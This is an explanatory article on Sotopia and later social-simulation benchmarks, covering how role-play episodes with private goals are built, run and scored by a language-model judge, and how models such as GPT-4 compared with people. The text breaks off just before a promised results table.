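# Social-simulation benchmarks for language-model agents with private goals: Sotopia and its successors

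## Why social skill is tested in simulated conversations

In social-simulation benchmarks, language models play characters in invented situations, talk to one another, and are scored on how well they handled the conversation. The best known is Sotopia, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in October 2023. In one of its situations, two friends are camping in the wilderness when the temperature drops sharply at night. One friend is instructed to share the only blanket, with a note that this friend is extremely cold and might do well to stress the benefits of sharing. The other is instructed to keep the blanket, because this friend tolerates cold poorly and feels they need it more. Neither can see the other's goal. They take turns to speak, and when the conversation ends, a separate language model reads it and grades both of them.

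Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) reprint the wording of the blanket scenario in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*. The description that both friends see does not mention a blanket. It appears only in their two goals, so the friends have to talk to find out how much those goals conflict. They could, for example, agree to take turns with it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also open *SOTOPIA* with the blanket, noting that even so small a request means reconciling one person's need for warmth with the other's need for personal space.

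Hwang and colleagues point out that models already work in customer service and job interviews, where understanding the other person matters. *SocialArena* (2026) adds psychological counselling, education and game characters to the list, but says that how well models handle such interactions is still an open question.

### Agents, goals and judges

A language model by itself produces text in response to text. To make it an agent, engineers wrap it in a program, called a harness, that shows it the situation, acts on what it writes, and shows it the result. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems that act, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback. Sotopia's agents meet this definition only minimally. At each turn, the program gives the model the scenario, the character to play and the conversation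 so far. The model then writes one action as text, which can be something to say, a gesture, a physical act such as playing music, or nothing at all. The model itself doesn't change during the conversation, so it can adapt only by reading the growing transcript. In some of the experiments, people typed the actions for a character instead of a model.

The model plays a character with a name, an age, an occupation, a personality and a secret, and it plays a different character in the next task. This role-play differs somewhat from the everyday use of an assistant, whose goal usually comes from the person it is talking to.

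A private goal is an instruction that only one side sees. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an antique chair for sale on a patio. Both agents know that the asking price is $100. The buyer's instructions set a target of $80 and the seller's set a target of $90, and neither agent sees the other's target. No price satisfies both, but neither agent can know that at the start. What else the characters know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers see nothing. Each agent therefore has only some of the facts, a condition called partial information.

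The judge is a language model that sees both agents' goals, reads the finished episode, and then writes a score and a justification. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's strongest model. Later work relies most on the goal score, which runs from 0 to 10. Zhou and colleagues also asked human raters the same questions. The raters' guidance uses the blanket example again, giving 0 to an agent that makes no progress and a higher score to one that made an effort or partly achieved its goal.

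### What fixed questions leave out

Researchers had tested models on social matters for years before this, mostly with fixed sets of questions. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains about 38,000 questions collected with the help of crowdworkers, each with a short situation and three possible answers. In one, Alex spills the food she has just prepared all over the floor, and the question is whether she will want to taste it, mop it up or run around in the mess. People got 84% right, while BERT-large, the best model in the paper, got 64.5%. Given only the three answers, without the situation or the question, BERT-large still got 45.5% on the development data. Guessing would give 33.3%, so part of the model's score came from the wording of the answers.

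Other tests draw on theory of mind, the psychological term for the ability to work out what another party knows, wants or believes. In the Sally–Anne story, Anne moves an object while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally thinks it is. ToMi (Le and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of very short, similar stories. In *FANToM* (2023), Kim, Sclar and colleagues objected that such stories are summaries, and that summaries tend to give away the answer. If the text states that Carlos did not see the apple move and so does not know where it is, the reader has little left to infer.

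FANToM, by Kim and colleagues, tests theory of mind with about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations. In one conversation, Kailey steps out for a coffee while her friends discuss Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. The model is asked what breed Kailey would think the dog is, and the correct answer is that she doesn't know. On average, models scored more than 70% lower than people. They could also answer one form of a question correctly but fail another that needed the same knowledge, which Kim and colleagues call illusory theory of mind.

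Yet FANToM, too, gives the model the full transcript of a finished conversation, including the part Kailey missed, and Kim and colleagues describe the model as an omniscient observer. Its answers can't change what Kailey says next. This is a serious limitation, because how well a social move works depends on how the other person responds. Zhou and colleagues give the example of selling a BMW for no less than $3,400. The seller can push for more if the buyer's first offer is high, but needs to argue for the car's value or threaten to walk away if it is low. A question with an answer key would have to fix the buyer's behaviour in advance, so it couldn't test the seller's skill at drawing the buyer out.

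As evidence that the difference matters in practice, Zhou and colleagues compare Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In published results on fixed benchmarks, Llama-2 had matched or beaten GPT-3.5. In Sotopia, it averaged a goal score of 5.38, compared with 6.45 for GPT-3.5, and in the transcripts it slipped out of character, failed to move the conversation along and responded poorly to its partner. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the fixed benchmarks measured general language ability, not social reasoning of the Social IQa or ToMi type. Some of the published figures may also belong to other versions of GPT-3.5, according to a footnote. The comparison supports the narrower claim that a general ranking need not carry over to conversation. A cleaner test would put the same models through a social question set and then through Sotopia.

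Fixed questions still have one large advantage, which is that they have right answers. A conversation about a blanket has no right answer, so the method needs a judge, and its results depend heavily on how good that judge is.

### From bargaining datasets to Sotopia

Researchers had already studied conversations between two parties with private goals before 2023. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) presented a large collection of negotiations between people, which *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) counts as 5,805 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios. The two sides divide a handful of objects without knowing what the objects are worth to each other. One Sotopia scenario has the same form. Two roommates split three books, two hats and a ball after a garage sale. The first values a book at 3 points and a hat at 2, the second values them the other way round,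 and both value the ball at 1. If the first roommate takes all the books and the second takes both hats, they have 9 and 6 points with the ball still to hand out, and no other division of the books and hats gives a higher total. To reach that division deliberately, they have to learn something about each other's preferences.

*Deal or No Deal?* also reported that dialogue agents negotiated much better when they were trained to achieve their goals than when they were trained only to produce likely human sentences. Two datasets by He and colleagues have a similar design. In MutualFriends (2017) two people look for a friend they have in common, and in CraigslistBargains (2018) a buyer and a seller haggle over a second-hand item. A simple rule can score all these tasks by checking the points, the match or the price. But each dataset covers only one kind of encounter, so none can accommodate Sotopia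 scenarios such as two roommates quarrelling over noise, or someone on a diet whose partner proposes a romantic dinner.

In 2023, Park and colleagues published work on generative agents, language-model characters that live together in a simulated town and are meant to behave like believable humans. Zhou and colleagues credit this and similar projects with showing what models can simulate, but criticize them for not systematically grading how well the characters interact with one another.

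Sotopia combines open-ended role-play with private goals and a score. Zhou and colleagues presented it in 2024 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Of its 90 scenarios, 40 started from entries in the bargaining and friend-finding datasets and another 20 from Social IQa, a fixed question set that Sotopia was meant to go beyond. Maarten Sap, the first author of Social IQa, and Xuhui Zhou, the first author of Sotopia, both worked on FANToM, which came out in the same month as Sotopia.

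### Measuring a model and simulating people

Such an environment can be used to measure how well a model handles people or to simulate how people behave, as a social scientist might do to try out a hypothesis before recruiting anyone. Because of these two origins, the two uses are easy to confuse. The campers could serve for both, but success would look different. A model being measured does well if it gets some warmth and keeps the friend, while a model simulating a person does well if it acts as a cold and tired person would, which might mean sulking, or giving in at once and resenting it.

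Zhou and colleagues say their main goal is to evaluate social intelligence, not to create agents indistinguishable from humans. *Is this the real life?* (2024), which Zhou and Sap wrote with others a few months later, uses the same kind of episode to study simulation, and its subtitle describes the success of such simulations as misleading. Its main measure is still the goal score, which it describes as a proxy for the success of the interaction. A high goal score is not evidence that people would have talked the same way. When GPT-4 and human participants played Sotopia's hardest tasks, GPT-4 produced 45.5 words per turn and the humans 16.8. That difference is a defect in a simulation of people, but in a test of social skill it matters only if talking at length hurts the agent's performance.

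Testing social skill therefore requires different evidence from simulating how people behave. A skill test needs scores that agree with careful human raters, and ideally some sign that models which score well also do well with real people. A simulation needs records of real people in the same situation to compare with the transcripts. *SocialVeil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of both kinds. It takes Sotopia conversations and makes one side hard to understand through vagueness, cultural mismatch or strong emotion. Its automatic scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.80, which bears on measurement. Human annotators also identified the type of barrier correctly about 68% of the time, which bears on realism, although recognising an emotional outburst is much weaker evidence than showing that upset people talk that way.

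Testing social skill can't be fully separated from simulating people. The agent under test needs a partner, and when that partner is a model, the test includes a simulated person. Success with an unusually agreeable partner is weak evidence of social skill. Sotopia's scoring also mixes the two uses. One of its seven dimensions, believability, covers how natural an agent's behaviour is and how well it fits the character. This is more a quality of a good simulation than a social skill, but the overall score averages it with the other six dimensions. Later surveys of the field do distinguish the two uses. *From Vision to Interaction* (2026) treats interactive benchmarks and simulated societies as separate lines of work, and criticises the simulations for lacking transparent, quantitative evaluation.

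### Uses in 2026

Researchers still use Sotopia to test models, sometimes with the original instructions, and also to train them. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) gives its judge the 2023 wording for the goal and relationship scores almost unchanged. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings as a training signal, and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) rewards individual utterances, then evaluates the trained model on Sotopia's seven dimensions.

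Researchers also build new environments from the old scenarios. Xuan and colleagues first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the scenarios' shared descriptions, because the originals could reveal goals that were supposed to be private. They then adapted the scenarios into 720 episodes, 180 for each of the three barriers and 180 without any.

Such wide reuse makes results easy to compare, but a flaw in Sotopia's scenarios or scoring could affect the findings of several studies at once. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls Sotopia the most authoritative benchmark in the field and lists three earlier papers whose methods were validated only on Sotopia and Sotopia-hard, a subset of its difficult tasks.

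## How a Sotopia episode is built and run

Sotopia builds each episode from a fixed set of 40 characters, a list of their relationships, and 90 scenarios, each with two private goals, one per character. The program picks a scenario, finds two characters whose relationship suits it, assigns each agent a character and a goal, and lets them talk. GPT-4 drafted almost all of the characters, relationships and scenarios in 2023, and Zhou and colleagues corrected them by hand.

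### Characters

Zhou and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to create fictional characters. Each character's name, age, gender, pronouns and occupation are free text. The other attributes come from lists used in psychology and include the Big Five personality traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), five moral values such as fairness and loyalty, ten personal values such as security and tradition, and four decision-making styles. In a second request, GPT-4 added a publicly known fact and a secret for each character.

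Attributes like these are related in complicated ways in real people, and drawing each one at random would produce some very odd characters. Zhou and colleagues therefore relied on GPT-4 to combine them plausibly, then fixed the few profiles that seemed unrealistic or inconsistent. The final cast has 20 men, 18 women and two nonbinary characters, aged 21 to 63.

The profile an agent receives is only a few sentences long. *SOTOPIA-π* reprints one full prompt, for an agent playing Samuel Anderson, a 29-year-old software developer who cooks well, acts on impulse, values enjoyment and secretly gives money to charity. His friend in the scenario is Mia Davis, a 50-year-old high school principal who has two cats, loves routine and respects authority. The agent has to improvise everything else about Samuel. Sotopia's public code stores the psychological labels and the prose description in separate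 fields, and anyone can add a character by filling in the same fields.

### Relationships and what they reveal

Two characters can be family, friends, romantic partners, acquaintances or strangers. Zhou and colleagues drew pairs of characters at random, asked GPT-4 to invent a relationship for each pair, and checked the answers against the profiles and against each other. They ended up with 31 family pairs, 30 pairs of friends, 30 romantic couples and 29 pairs of acquaintances, and they added 30 pairs of strangers. (The paper gives the number of pairs sent to GPT-4 as 90, but the four counts add up to 120.)

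GPT-4 also wrote a background story for each relationship, but the experiments didn't use these stories. Two friends in an episode are therefore labeled "friends" but have no shared past unless the agents make one up as they talk.

The relationship determines which scenarios a pair can play, since a family dinner needs a family. It also determines how much each agent can see of the other's profile:

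| Information | Family, friends, romantic partners | Acquaintances | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Own profile, secret and goal | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Partner's name, occupation, pronouns and public fact | Visible | Visible | Hidden |
| Partner's age, personality, values and decision style | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Partner's secret | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
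| Partner's private goal | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The program hides information from an agent by replacing it in that agent's prompt. For example, Samuel's prompt describes Mia's job, cats and personality, but lists her secret and goal as "Unknown".

A good move can depend on how much of the other character's profile an agent can see. Zhou and colleagues give the example of asking a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call. If the partner values conformity, pointing out that texting is rude may work best. If the partner is caring and good with feelings, saying that it hurts may work better. A romantic partner can see these traits in the profile, while a stranger would have to discover them in conversation. The same scenario can therefore test somewhat different skills depending on which characters are in it.

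### Scenarios and goals

For 60 of the 90 scenarios, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short entry from an existing dataset and asked it to write a situation with two goals. Twenty entries came from Social Chemistry, a collection of social and moral norms, 20 from the question set Social IQa, 10 from NormBank, which records what is normal in particular situations, and 10 from Deal or No Deal. They told GPT-4 to find a point on which the two sides might disagree at first and would have to resolve together, so even scenarios that look friendly are designed to contain some conflict of interest. For the other 30 scenarios, they filled in templates with data from CraigslistBargains and MutualFriends and had GPT-4 smooth the wording.

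The original paper and *SOTOPIA-π*, which share several authors, both list six source datasets, but *SOTOPIA-π* includes Persuasion for Good and MindCraft instead of CraigslistBargains and MutualFriends.

Zhou and colleagues read every generated scenario, edited where necessary and discarded 10%. Under their guidelines, situations should be plausible, gender-neutral and free of particular names and occupations, and hints should not be too specific. A goal could mention offering "financial benefits", but not buying the other person a boba tea.

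This manual checking probably mattered. *SOTOPIA-π* generated several hundred more tasks for training without it. One of the two examples in the paper is about two friends who have fallen out, and it instructs the second friend to understand the second friend's own feelings. GPT-4 had evidently mixed up the two sides.

Even the checked goals come with a lot of help for the agent. Samuel's goal is to convince his friend to join a weekend trip, and his instructions add that the trip will be more fun with more people, that the friends can share the expenses, and that he could offer some material benefit. In the sample reply, Samuel competently presents the first two arguments to Mia. Because both were in the instructions, the reply shows little about whether the agent could have thought of them itself.

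GPT-4 helped write these scenarios and also played them, coming first among the four models in the original experiments. Helping to write them may have given it an advantage. The experiments didn't include a separate set of human-written scenarios for comparison.

Zhou and colleagues chose five pairs of characters for each of the 90 scenarios, which gives 450 tasks. They restricted the choice mainly by relationship, so a character's profile can conflict with the scenario. In one episode, two prison inmates talk shortly before one of them is executed. The inmates are played by Sasha Ramirez, described in her profile as a dedicated police officer, and Lily Greenberg, a successful lawyer. An agent told to stay in character has to reconcile its profile with the prison setting or ignore one of them.

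### Bargaining over a chair

In the antique chair example, the list price is $100, the buyer aims to pay $80, and the seller aims to get $90. These private goals conflict because any price between $80 and $90 leaves the two agents a combined $10 short of their targets. At $88, the buyer misses by $8 and the seller by $2. Neither agent knows the size of the combined shortfall. If they fail to agree, the buyer gets no chair and the seller gets no money.

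In the scenarios built from CraigslistBargains, a formula sets the seller's target. The asking price and the buyer's target come from the dataset. The program then draws a random markup and computes

seller's target = asking price / (1 + markup).

Whether the buyer's and seller's goals conflict depends on the size of the markup. Suppose the asking price is $100 and the buyer aims to pay $80. A markup of 0.11 gives the seller a target of about $90, as with the chair, so the goals conflict. A markup of 0.25 gives a target of $80, so both can meet their goals at exactly that price. A markup of 0.5 lowers the seller's target to $66.67, and any price from there up to $80 satisfies both sides.

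In one published episode that uses this template, the item is a new Samsung phone priced at $650. The seller's target is $610 and the buyer's is $454, a gap of $156. The markup must have been 650/610 − 1, or about 0.066. The goals also include a penalty for a price much worse than the target and a bonus for a better one. Zhou and colleagues describe no formula for either, so the judge has to decide how to score a given price.

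That markup is surprisingly small. According to the paper, the program draws markups from an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.5, which has a mean of 2. At that rate, half of all sellers would have a target below 42% of their asking price, and only about 3% of markups would be as low as the phone seller's. In about 80% of draws, the phone seller's target would be no higher than the buyer's $454, so both could easily meet their targets. The example may have been an unusual draw, or the code may treat 0.5 as the mean, as some software libraries do, which would reduce that 80% to about 40%. Either way, bargaining scenarios that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty, so the targets have to be checked before comparing scores.

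The phone episode also shows that an agent can reveal its own private goal. The seller offers to settle at $620 and adds that this is slightly above their target price. The buyer, played by a person, now has a good idea of the seller's limit and counters with $400.

### What happens in a turn

The two agents take strict turns. Each prompt contains the task, the conversation so far, a list of permitted actions, and instructions to pursue the character's goal in a way that fits the character's traits and to keep the conversation natural. The model returns a short structured text with two fields, the action's type and its content.

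There are five types of action:

- *speak*, followed by the words;
- *non-verbal communication*, such as a smile or a hug;
- *action*, meaning a physical act such as calling 911;
- *none*, to stay silent or let the other agent finish;
- *leave*, to end the conversation.

In the trip scenario, Samuel invites Mia at turn 1. She replies at turn 2 that she has commitments that weekend and suggests another. At turn 3 the program prompts the model playing Samuel for his next action, and the model returns a line of speech. Samuel could instead have raised an eyebrow or, as *SOTOPIA-π* suggests, shown Mia some photos of the scenery.

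When an agent takes a physical action, the program adds the sentence describing it to the transcript and passes the transcript to the other agent. Unlike a video game, it does not simulate a physical world. If a character calls 911, no dispatcher answers. If one camper writes that he wraps himself in the blanket, he has it only to the extent that his friend goes along with it and the judge accepts it. Zhou and colleagues illustrate an episode with the campers in which Mia asks for the blanket, then asks to share it, and William refuses both times. She says she will put on more layers, and her final action is to do so and move away from him. This physical action has only a social effect, and the sample verdict is that she missed her goal and that the friendship seems worse.

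### How an episode ends

An episode ends when an agent leaves or when the conversation reaches 20 turns. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025), a later study of training methods, specifies that each response counts as one turn, so each agent has at most ten. Zhou and colleagues chose the 20-turn limit because people could normally finish most of the tasks within it. The version of the software used for *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* also has a limit of two "stale" turns, to stop conversations in which nothing is happening.

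The prompt allows an agent to leave if it has achieved its goals, if the conversation makes it uncomfortable, if it is bored or has lost patience, or for any other reason. The standard template gives the current turn number but doesn't mention the limit of 20. This could matter in bargaining, where people often make their largest concessions just before a deadline. An agent that holds out for a better price may run out of turns without knowing the end was close.

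Recent models often leave the conversation before the turn limit. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested two current models on 70 difficult tasks. Each model played both sides of each task three times with GPT-4o as its partner, for 420 episodes per model. When the models reasoned before each move, Qwen3.8-Flash left in 52.4% of its episodes and reached the turn limit in 24.0%. DeepSeek-v4-Flash left in 41.9% and reached the limit in 12.4%. In most of the other episodes, GPT-4o presumably left.

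These figures depend partly on how the program communicates with the model. Chen and colleagues also had the models make each move as a tool call, the format a model normally uses to run a search or execute code, and the program returned the partner's reply as the tool's result. The permitted actions were the same, but Qwen left the conversation in 77.9% of episodes and DeepSeek in 73.6%, and each reached the turn limit in fewer than 5%. The models could also keep their earlier private reasoning from turn to turn in this setup, so the message format wasn't the only change.

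Zhou and colleagues set the agents' temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 1 to get varied responses. The same task can therefore produce many different conversations, and an episode is one sample of them.

### The formal model

Zhou and colleagues also define Sotopia in the mathematical terms of reinforcement learning, as a mixed-motive Markov game. In a Markov game, several agents act in a shared environment, and what happens next depends only on the environment's current state and the agents' actions. "Mixed-motive" means that the agents' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. For example, the two campers both want to stay friends, but there is only one blanket.

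The starting point is a standard model with the long name "decentralized partially observable Markov decision process", or Dec-POMDP. It describes N agents that each see only part of the situation and choose their own actions. It has six components, which take the following form in Sotopia:

- The *state* is the task together with the history of the episode so far.
- The *actions* are the five types above, with free text for the content of the first three.
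- An agent's *observation* is the history, the scenario, its own goal and profile, and the visible part of its partner's profile.
- The *observation function* is the rule that hides goals, secrets and parts of profiles.
- The *transition function* adds the latest action to the history. If h is the history and a is the action at turn t, the next history is simply h followed by a.
- The *reward function* gives each agent a list of M numbers, one for each dimension that the judge scores.

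In a standard Dec-POMDP, all agents share one reward, so it describes a team. Sotopia extends this by giving each agent its own vector of rewards. An episode with two agents and seven dimensions therefore produces 14 numbers. An agent can do well on one dimension and badly on another, for example if it gets the blanket but loses the friend. Sotopia also extends the Dec-POMDP with a procedure that can keep generating new tasks.

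Agents act in a fixed order. With N agents, agent i acts at turn t only when t ≡ i mod N, meaning that t and i leave the same remainder when divided by N. With two agents, agent 1 acts on odd turns and agent 2 on even turns. With three, agent 1 would act at turns 1, 4, 7 and so on.

This definition is useful mainly for stating exactly who knows what and who moves when. It doesn't provide a way to calculate the best move, because the actions include any sentence and the reward depends on how a judge rates the finished conversation. In a simple game, one could write down the reward for every outcome and solve for a good strategy. The Markov property also adds little, because the state already contains the complete history.

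### What the simulated world leaves out

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, including the use of only two agents in their experiments, although the software allows more. With two agents, nobody can form a coalition, play to an audience or be left out of a conversation. Some later benchmarks add groups and linked episodes.

Agents also take turns in strict alternation, whereas people interrupt each other, hesitate, and send several messages before getting a reply. An agent can choose *none* while the other continues, so, as Zhou and colleagues argue, strict alternation can represent any orderly conversation if it runs long enough. But each silence uses up one of the 20 turns, and agents still can't interrupt each other.

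The five relationship types are coarse. There is no separate category for colleagues and classmates, or for a boss and an employee, whose difference in power would affect almost any request. The 40 characters also cover only a small part of the possible range, as Zhou and colleagues say.

Finally, each goal stays the same throughout a short episode, whereas people revise their goals as they learn more. In what appears to be Samuel's trip scenario, Chen and colleagues found that the invitation for the original weekend failed in all 90 episodes they examined. In 40 of them, though, the friends agreed on a later date or a definite next step in planning a trip. A person in Samuel's place might well decide he wanted a later trip, but the agent's instructions can't change, and the judge scores it against its original goal.

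## How an episode is scored, and what the scores show

In SOTOPIA-Eval, Sotopia's scoring scheme, the judge gives each agent a whole-number score on each of seven dimensions. Zhou and colleagues used more than one dimension because people in a conversation usually have several unstated aims besides the main one, such as staying friends, saving money or keeping a secret.

### The seven dimensions

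| Dimension | Range | What the judge has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | What the agent's private goal was, and how far the agent achieved it |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the agent behaved naturally and in keeping with its character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | What the agent learned, and whether the information was new and important to it |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | What the agent wanted to hide, and whether it succeeded |
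| Relationship | −5 to 5 | How the relationship changed, and whether the agent's reputation did |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the agent broke moral rules or laws |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | What the agent gained or lost materially, from cash or food to a job |

The instructions for scoring believability list warning signs: an agent that seems confused about who it is, repeats the other's words for no reason, or is too polite for the situation. The secret and social rules dimensions have no positive scores because Zhou and colleagues treat discretion and decent behaviour as the minimum expected.

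The ranges are hard to use without examples, and the human raters received some. A 5 for relationship means something like strangers becoming best friends, and a −5 means the two will never speak again, so just reaching an agreement deserves a 0 or a 1. Winning a pizza is worth 1 point of financial benefit. For social rules, a −10 means a serious crime, and the guidance lists as a mistake one rater's −8 for a character who took more than his fair share of some possessions. The instructions printed for GPT-4 describe the ends of each range but don't include these examples.

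The dimensions overlap, so a seller who gets a good price for a chair scores higher on both goal and financial benefit. One act can also raise one score and lower another. In another of the raters' examples, a character called Eli admits to a secret affair, and the relationship improves because he was honest. The same admission would presumably lower his secret score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a secret can build trust, but the secret score can only go down.

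### From seven scores to one

The overall score is the plain average:

overall = (goal + believability + knowledge + secret + relationship + social rules + financial benefit) / 7

Every dimension's range is ten points wide, so in principle all dimensions count equally. The highest possible overall score is (10 + 10 + 10 + 0 + 5 + 0 + 5) / 7, or about 5.71, and the lowest is about −4.29.

Under the raters' guidance, even an excellent conversation would score well below 5.71, so a score between 3 and 4 is much better than it looks. Suppose a buyer gets the antique chair at the target price, stays perfectly in character, learns a little about the chair and parts from the seller on good terms. Reasonable scores might be 10 for goal, 10 for believability, 3 for knowledge, and 1 each for relationship and financial benefit. These add up to 25, which gives an overall score of 3.57.

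In the 2023 experiments, Zhou and colleagues had four models play the 450 tasks in every pairing, with GPT-4 as the judge. The fourth model, MPT-30b-chat, was an open model from the company MosaicML. These are the averages over all partners, with the overall score worked out from the seven rows above it:

| Dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70b-chat | MPT-30b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 7.62 | 6.45 | 5.38 | 4.10 |
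| Believability | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 | 6.17 |
| Knowledge | 3.73 | 3.40 | 3.11 | 2.11 |
| Secret | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Relationship | 1.94 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Social rules | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Financial benefit | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| **Overall** | **3.31** | **2.93** | **2.52** | **1.87** |

GPT-4's seven scores add up to 23.17 and GPT-3.5's to 20.53, a difference of 2.64 points before averaging. The goal score accounts for 1.17 of those points (44%), relationship for 0.71 (27%), and financial benefit and knowledge for about an eighth each. Believability adds only 0.13. Social rules and secret together reduce the difference by 0.05 because GPT-4 was slightly worse than GPT-3.5 at keeping secrets.

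All four models scored within 0.04 of one another on social rules and within 0.07 on secret, on scales ten points wide. These two dimensions therefore have almost no influence on the ranking, although they make up two-sevenths of the formula.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both score above 9 on believability, with little difference between them, but believability accounts for 31% of the gap between GPT-4 and MPT. It therefore identifies models that can't play a consistent character, and is of little use for comparing those that can. The top scores may be close together partly because the judge scores generously. Human raters who scored a sample of the episodes gave believability scores of 7.63 to GPT-4, 6.80 to GPT-3.5 and 4.28 to Llama-2.

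An average close to zero can also result from rare but serious failures. GPT-4's −0.14 for secret could reflect many small slips, or a single episode out of 71 in which it leaked a critical secret and scored the full −10. That one leak would lower its average overall score by 0.02. For someone deciding whether to trust a model with confidential information, the share of episodes with a leak would be more useful than either average.

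### What the 2023 experiments found

The human raters, who didn't score MPT, ranked the other three models in the same order as the judge. They gave lower overall scores than the judge did, at 2.81 for GPT-4, 2.18 for GPT-3.5 and 1.48 for Llama-2.

Zhou and colleagues also found that weak partners dragged down strong ones, and suggest that this happens because most of the scenarios are fundamentally cooperative. In one episode, GPT-4 and Llama-2 had to find a mutual friend, so each needed the other to answer questions about its friends. Llama-2 kept failing to answer. GPT-4 pointed out that its question had gone unanswered and tried to steer the conversation back, but both agents failed the task.

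An agent's score in Sotopia therefore depends partly on its partner. GPT-4's 7.62 is its average with a particular set of partners, and would have been different with a stronger or weaker set.

All four models sometimes leaked secrets. In the episode with the two prison inmates, for example, Sasha's goal is to persuade Lily to confess, and the model playing Sasha opens by admitting the secret in her profile, that she covered up for her brother. Zhou and colleagues present this as a failure, but it could also be a tactic, since people sometimes confide in others to get them to open up. Lily praises Sasha's courage but still refuses to confess.

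Some of the models' moves were inventive. When a friend on a road trip asked GPT-4's character to take a turn driving, GPT-4 suggested that they pull over and rest, without agreeing or refusing to drive.

### How Zhou and colleagues chose the hard tasks

Testing people is expensive, so Zhou and colleagues compared them with GPT-4 on only 20 tasks, which they called Sotopia-hard. To find these tasks, they estimated how much better a model could conceivably do on each task than GPT-4 might do on a bad day:

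difficulty = (average for all models + 3 standard deviations) − (average for GPT-4 − 3 standard deviations)

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between episodes. Neither estimate can fall outside the scale. Zhou and colleagues ranked the tasks by this difference and kept the top 20.

To see which tasks the formula selects, suppose that on one task the goal scores of all the models average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and GPT-4's average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The estimated best score is 7 + 3 = 10, and GPT-4's estimated worst is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, so the difficulty is the difference, 8.5. On another task, suppose every model scores about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimates are 1.6 and 0.4, so the difficulty is 1.2. The formula therefore excludes a task that no model can do, which is sensible because the task may be impossible.

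The formula also gives a high difficulty to tasks on which GPT-4's scores vary widely, even if it usually does well on them. If GPT-4 averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2, its worst estimate is 2. With a best estimate of 10, the difficulty is 8, nearly as high as in the first example.

Zhou and colleagues picked these tasks because GPT-4 had trouble with them, so the set makes it hard to compare GPT-4 fairly with other models or with people. They found that the other models had trouble too. Later papers use the name Sotopia-hard for a larger set of 70 tasks built from 14 scenarios.

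### People against GPT-4

On the 20 hard tasks, Zhou and colleagues collected 20 episodes between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4. The participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model. With GPT-4 as the judge, people averaged a goal score of 6.15 when they played each other and 5.95 when they played GPT-4. GPT-4 averaged 4.85 against people, significantly lower than both human averages.

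The transcripts suggest some reasons. As the buyer of the Samsung phone, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering exactly its target price, so haggling could only push the price above it. Human buyers opened lower and often settled below the target. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 tended to propose that each choose a few songs, while people insisted on their assigned goals.

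People's turns were also only a little over a third as long as GPT-4's. Zhou and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 would restate what the other person had said before answering, which counsellors call active listening. People usually answered without doing this. GPT-4 probably picked up the habit from training on human feedback.

The human advantage is less solid than the goal scores suggest, because it nearly disappears in the overall score. The average across the seven published dimensions is 2.59 for GPT-4, 2.68 for people paired with GPT-4 and 2.72 for people paired with each other. People paired with GPT-4 scored 1.10 points higher than it did on goal but 0.60 lower on social rules, where GPT-4 had a perfect 0. They seem to have been pushier and sometimes ruder, so whether they did better depends on how much weight one gives to that behavior.

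Second, the result changes somewhat with human raters. They gave goal scores of 5.25 to GPT-4, 6.53 to people paired with GPT-4, and 6.05 to people paired with each other. Only the 6.53 is significantly higher than GPT-4's score. With so few episodes, this is good evidence only that people did better than GPT-4 on tasks chosen because GPT-4 found them hard. It doesn't show how the two would compare on ordinary Sotopia tasks.

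### GPT-5.5 and the choice of partner

Models have improved a great deal since 2023. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* reports scores for seven general-purpose models from the generation after GPT-4, with GPT-4o as partner and judge. Their goal scores ranged from 7.82 to 8.42 on the full set of tasks and from 6.20 to 6.97 on Sotopia-hard. Models built for lengthy reasoning had no advantage. On the hard tasks, OpenAI's o1 scored 6.65 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.20. GPT-4o scored highest on these tasks, though it was grading itself.

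Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, as a reference point for the small models they trained in *SocialRL*. GPT-5.5 averaged 8.66 on the full set and 7.99 on Sotopia-hard. The second figure is an average over four partners, and its score varied widely depending on the partner. The table gives goal scores on Sotopia-hard for GPT-5.5 and for four small open models before any extra training. The number at the end of each small model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

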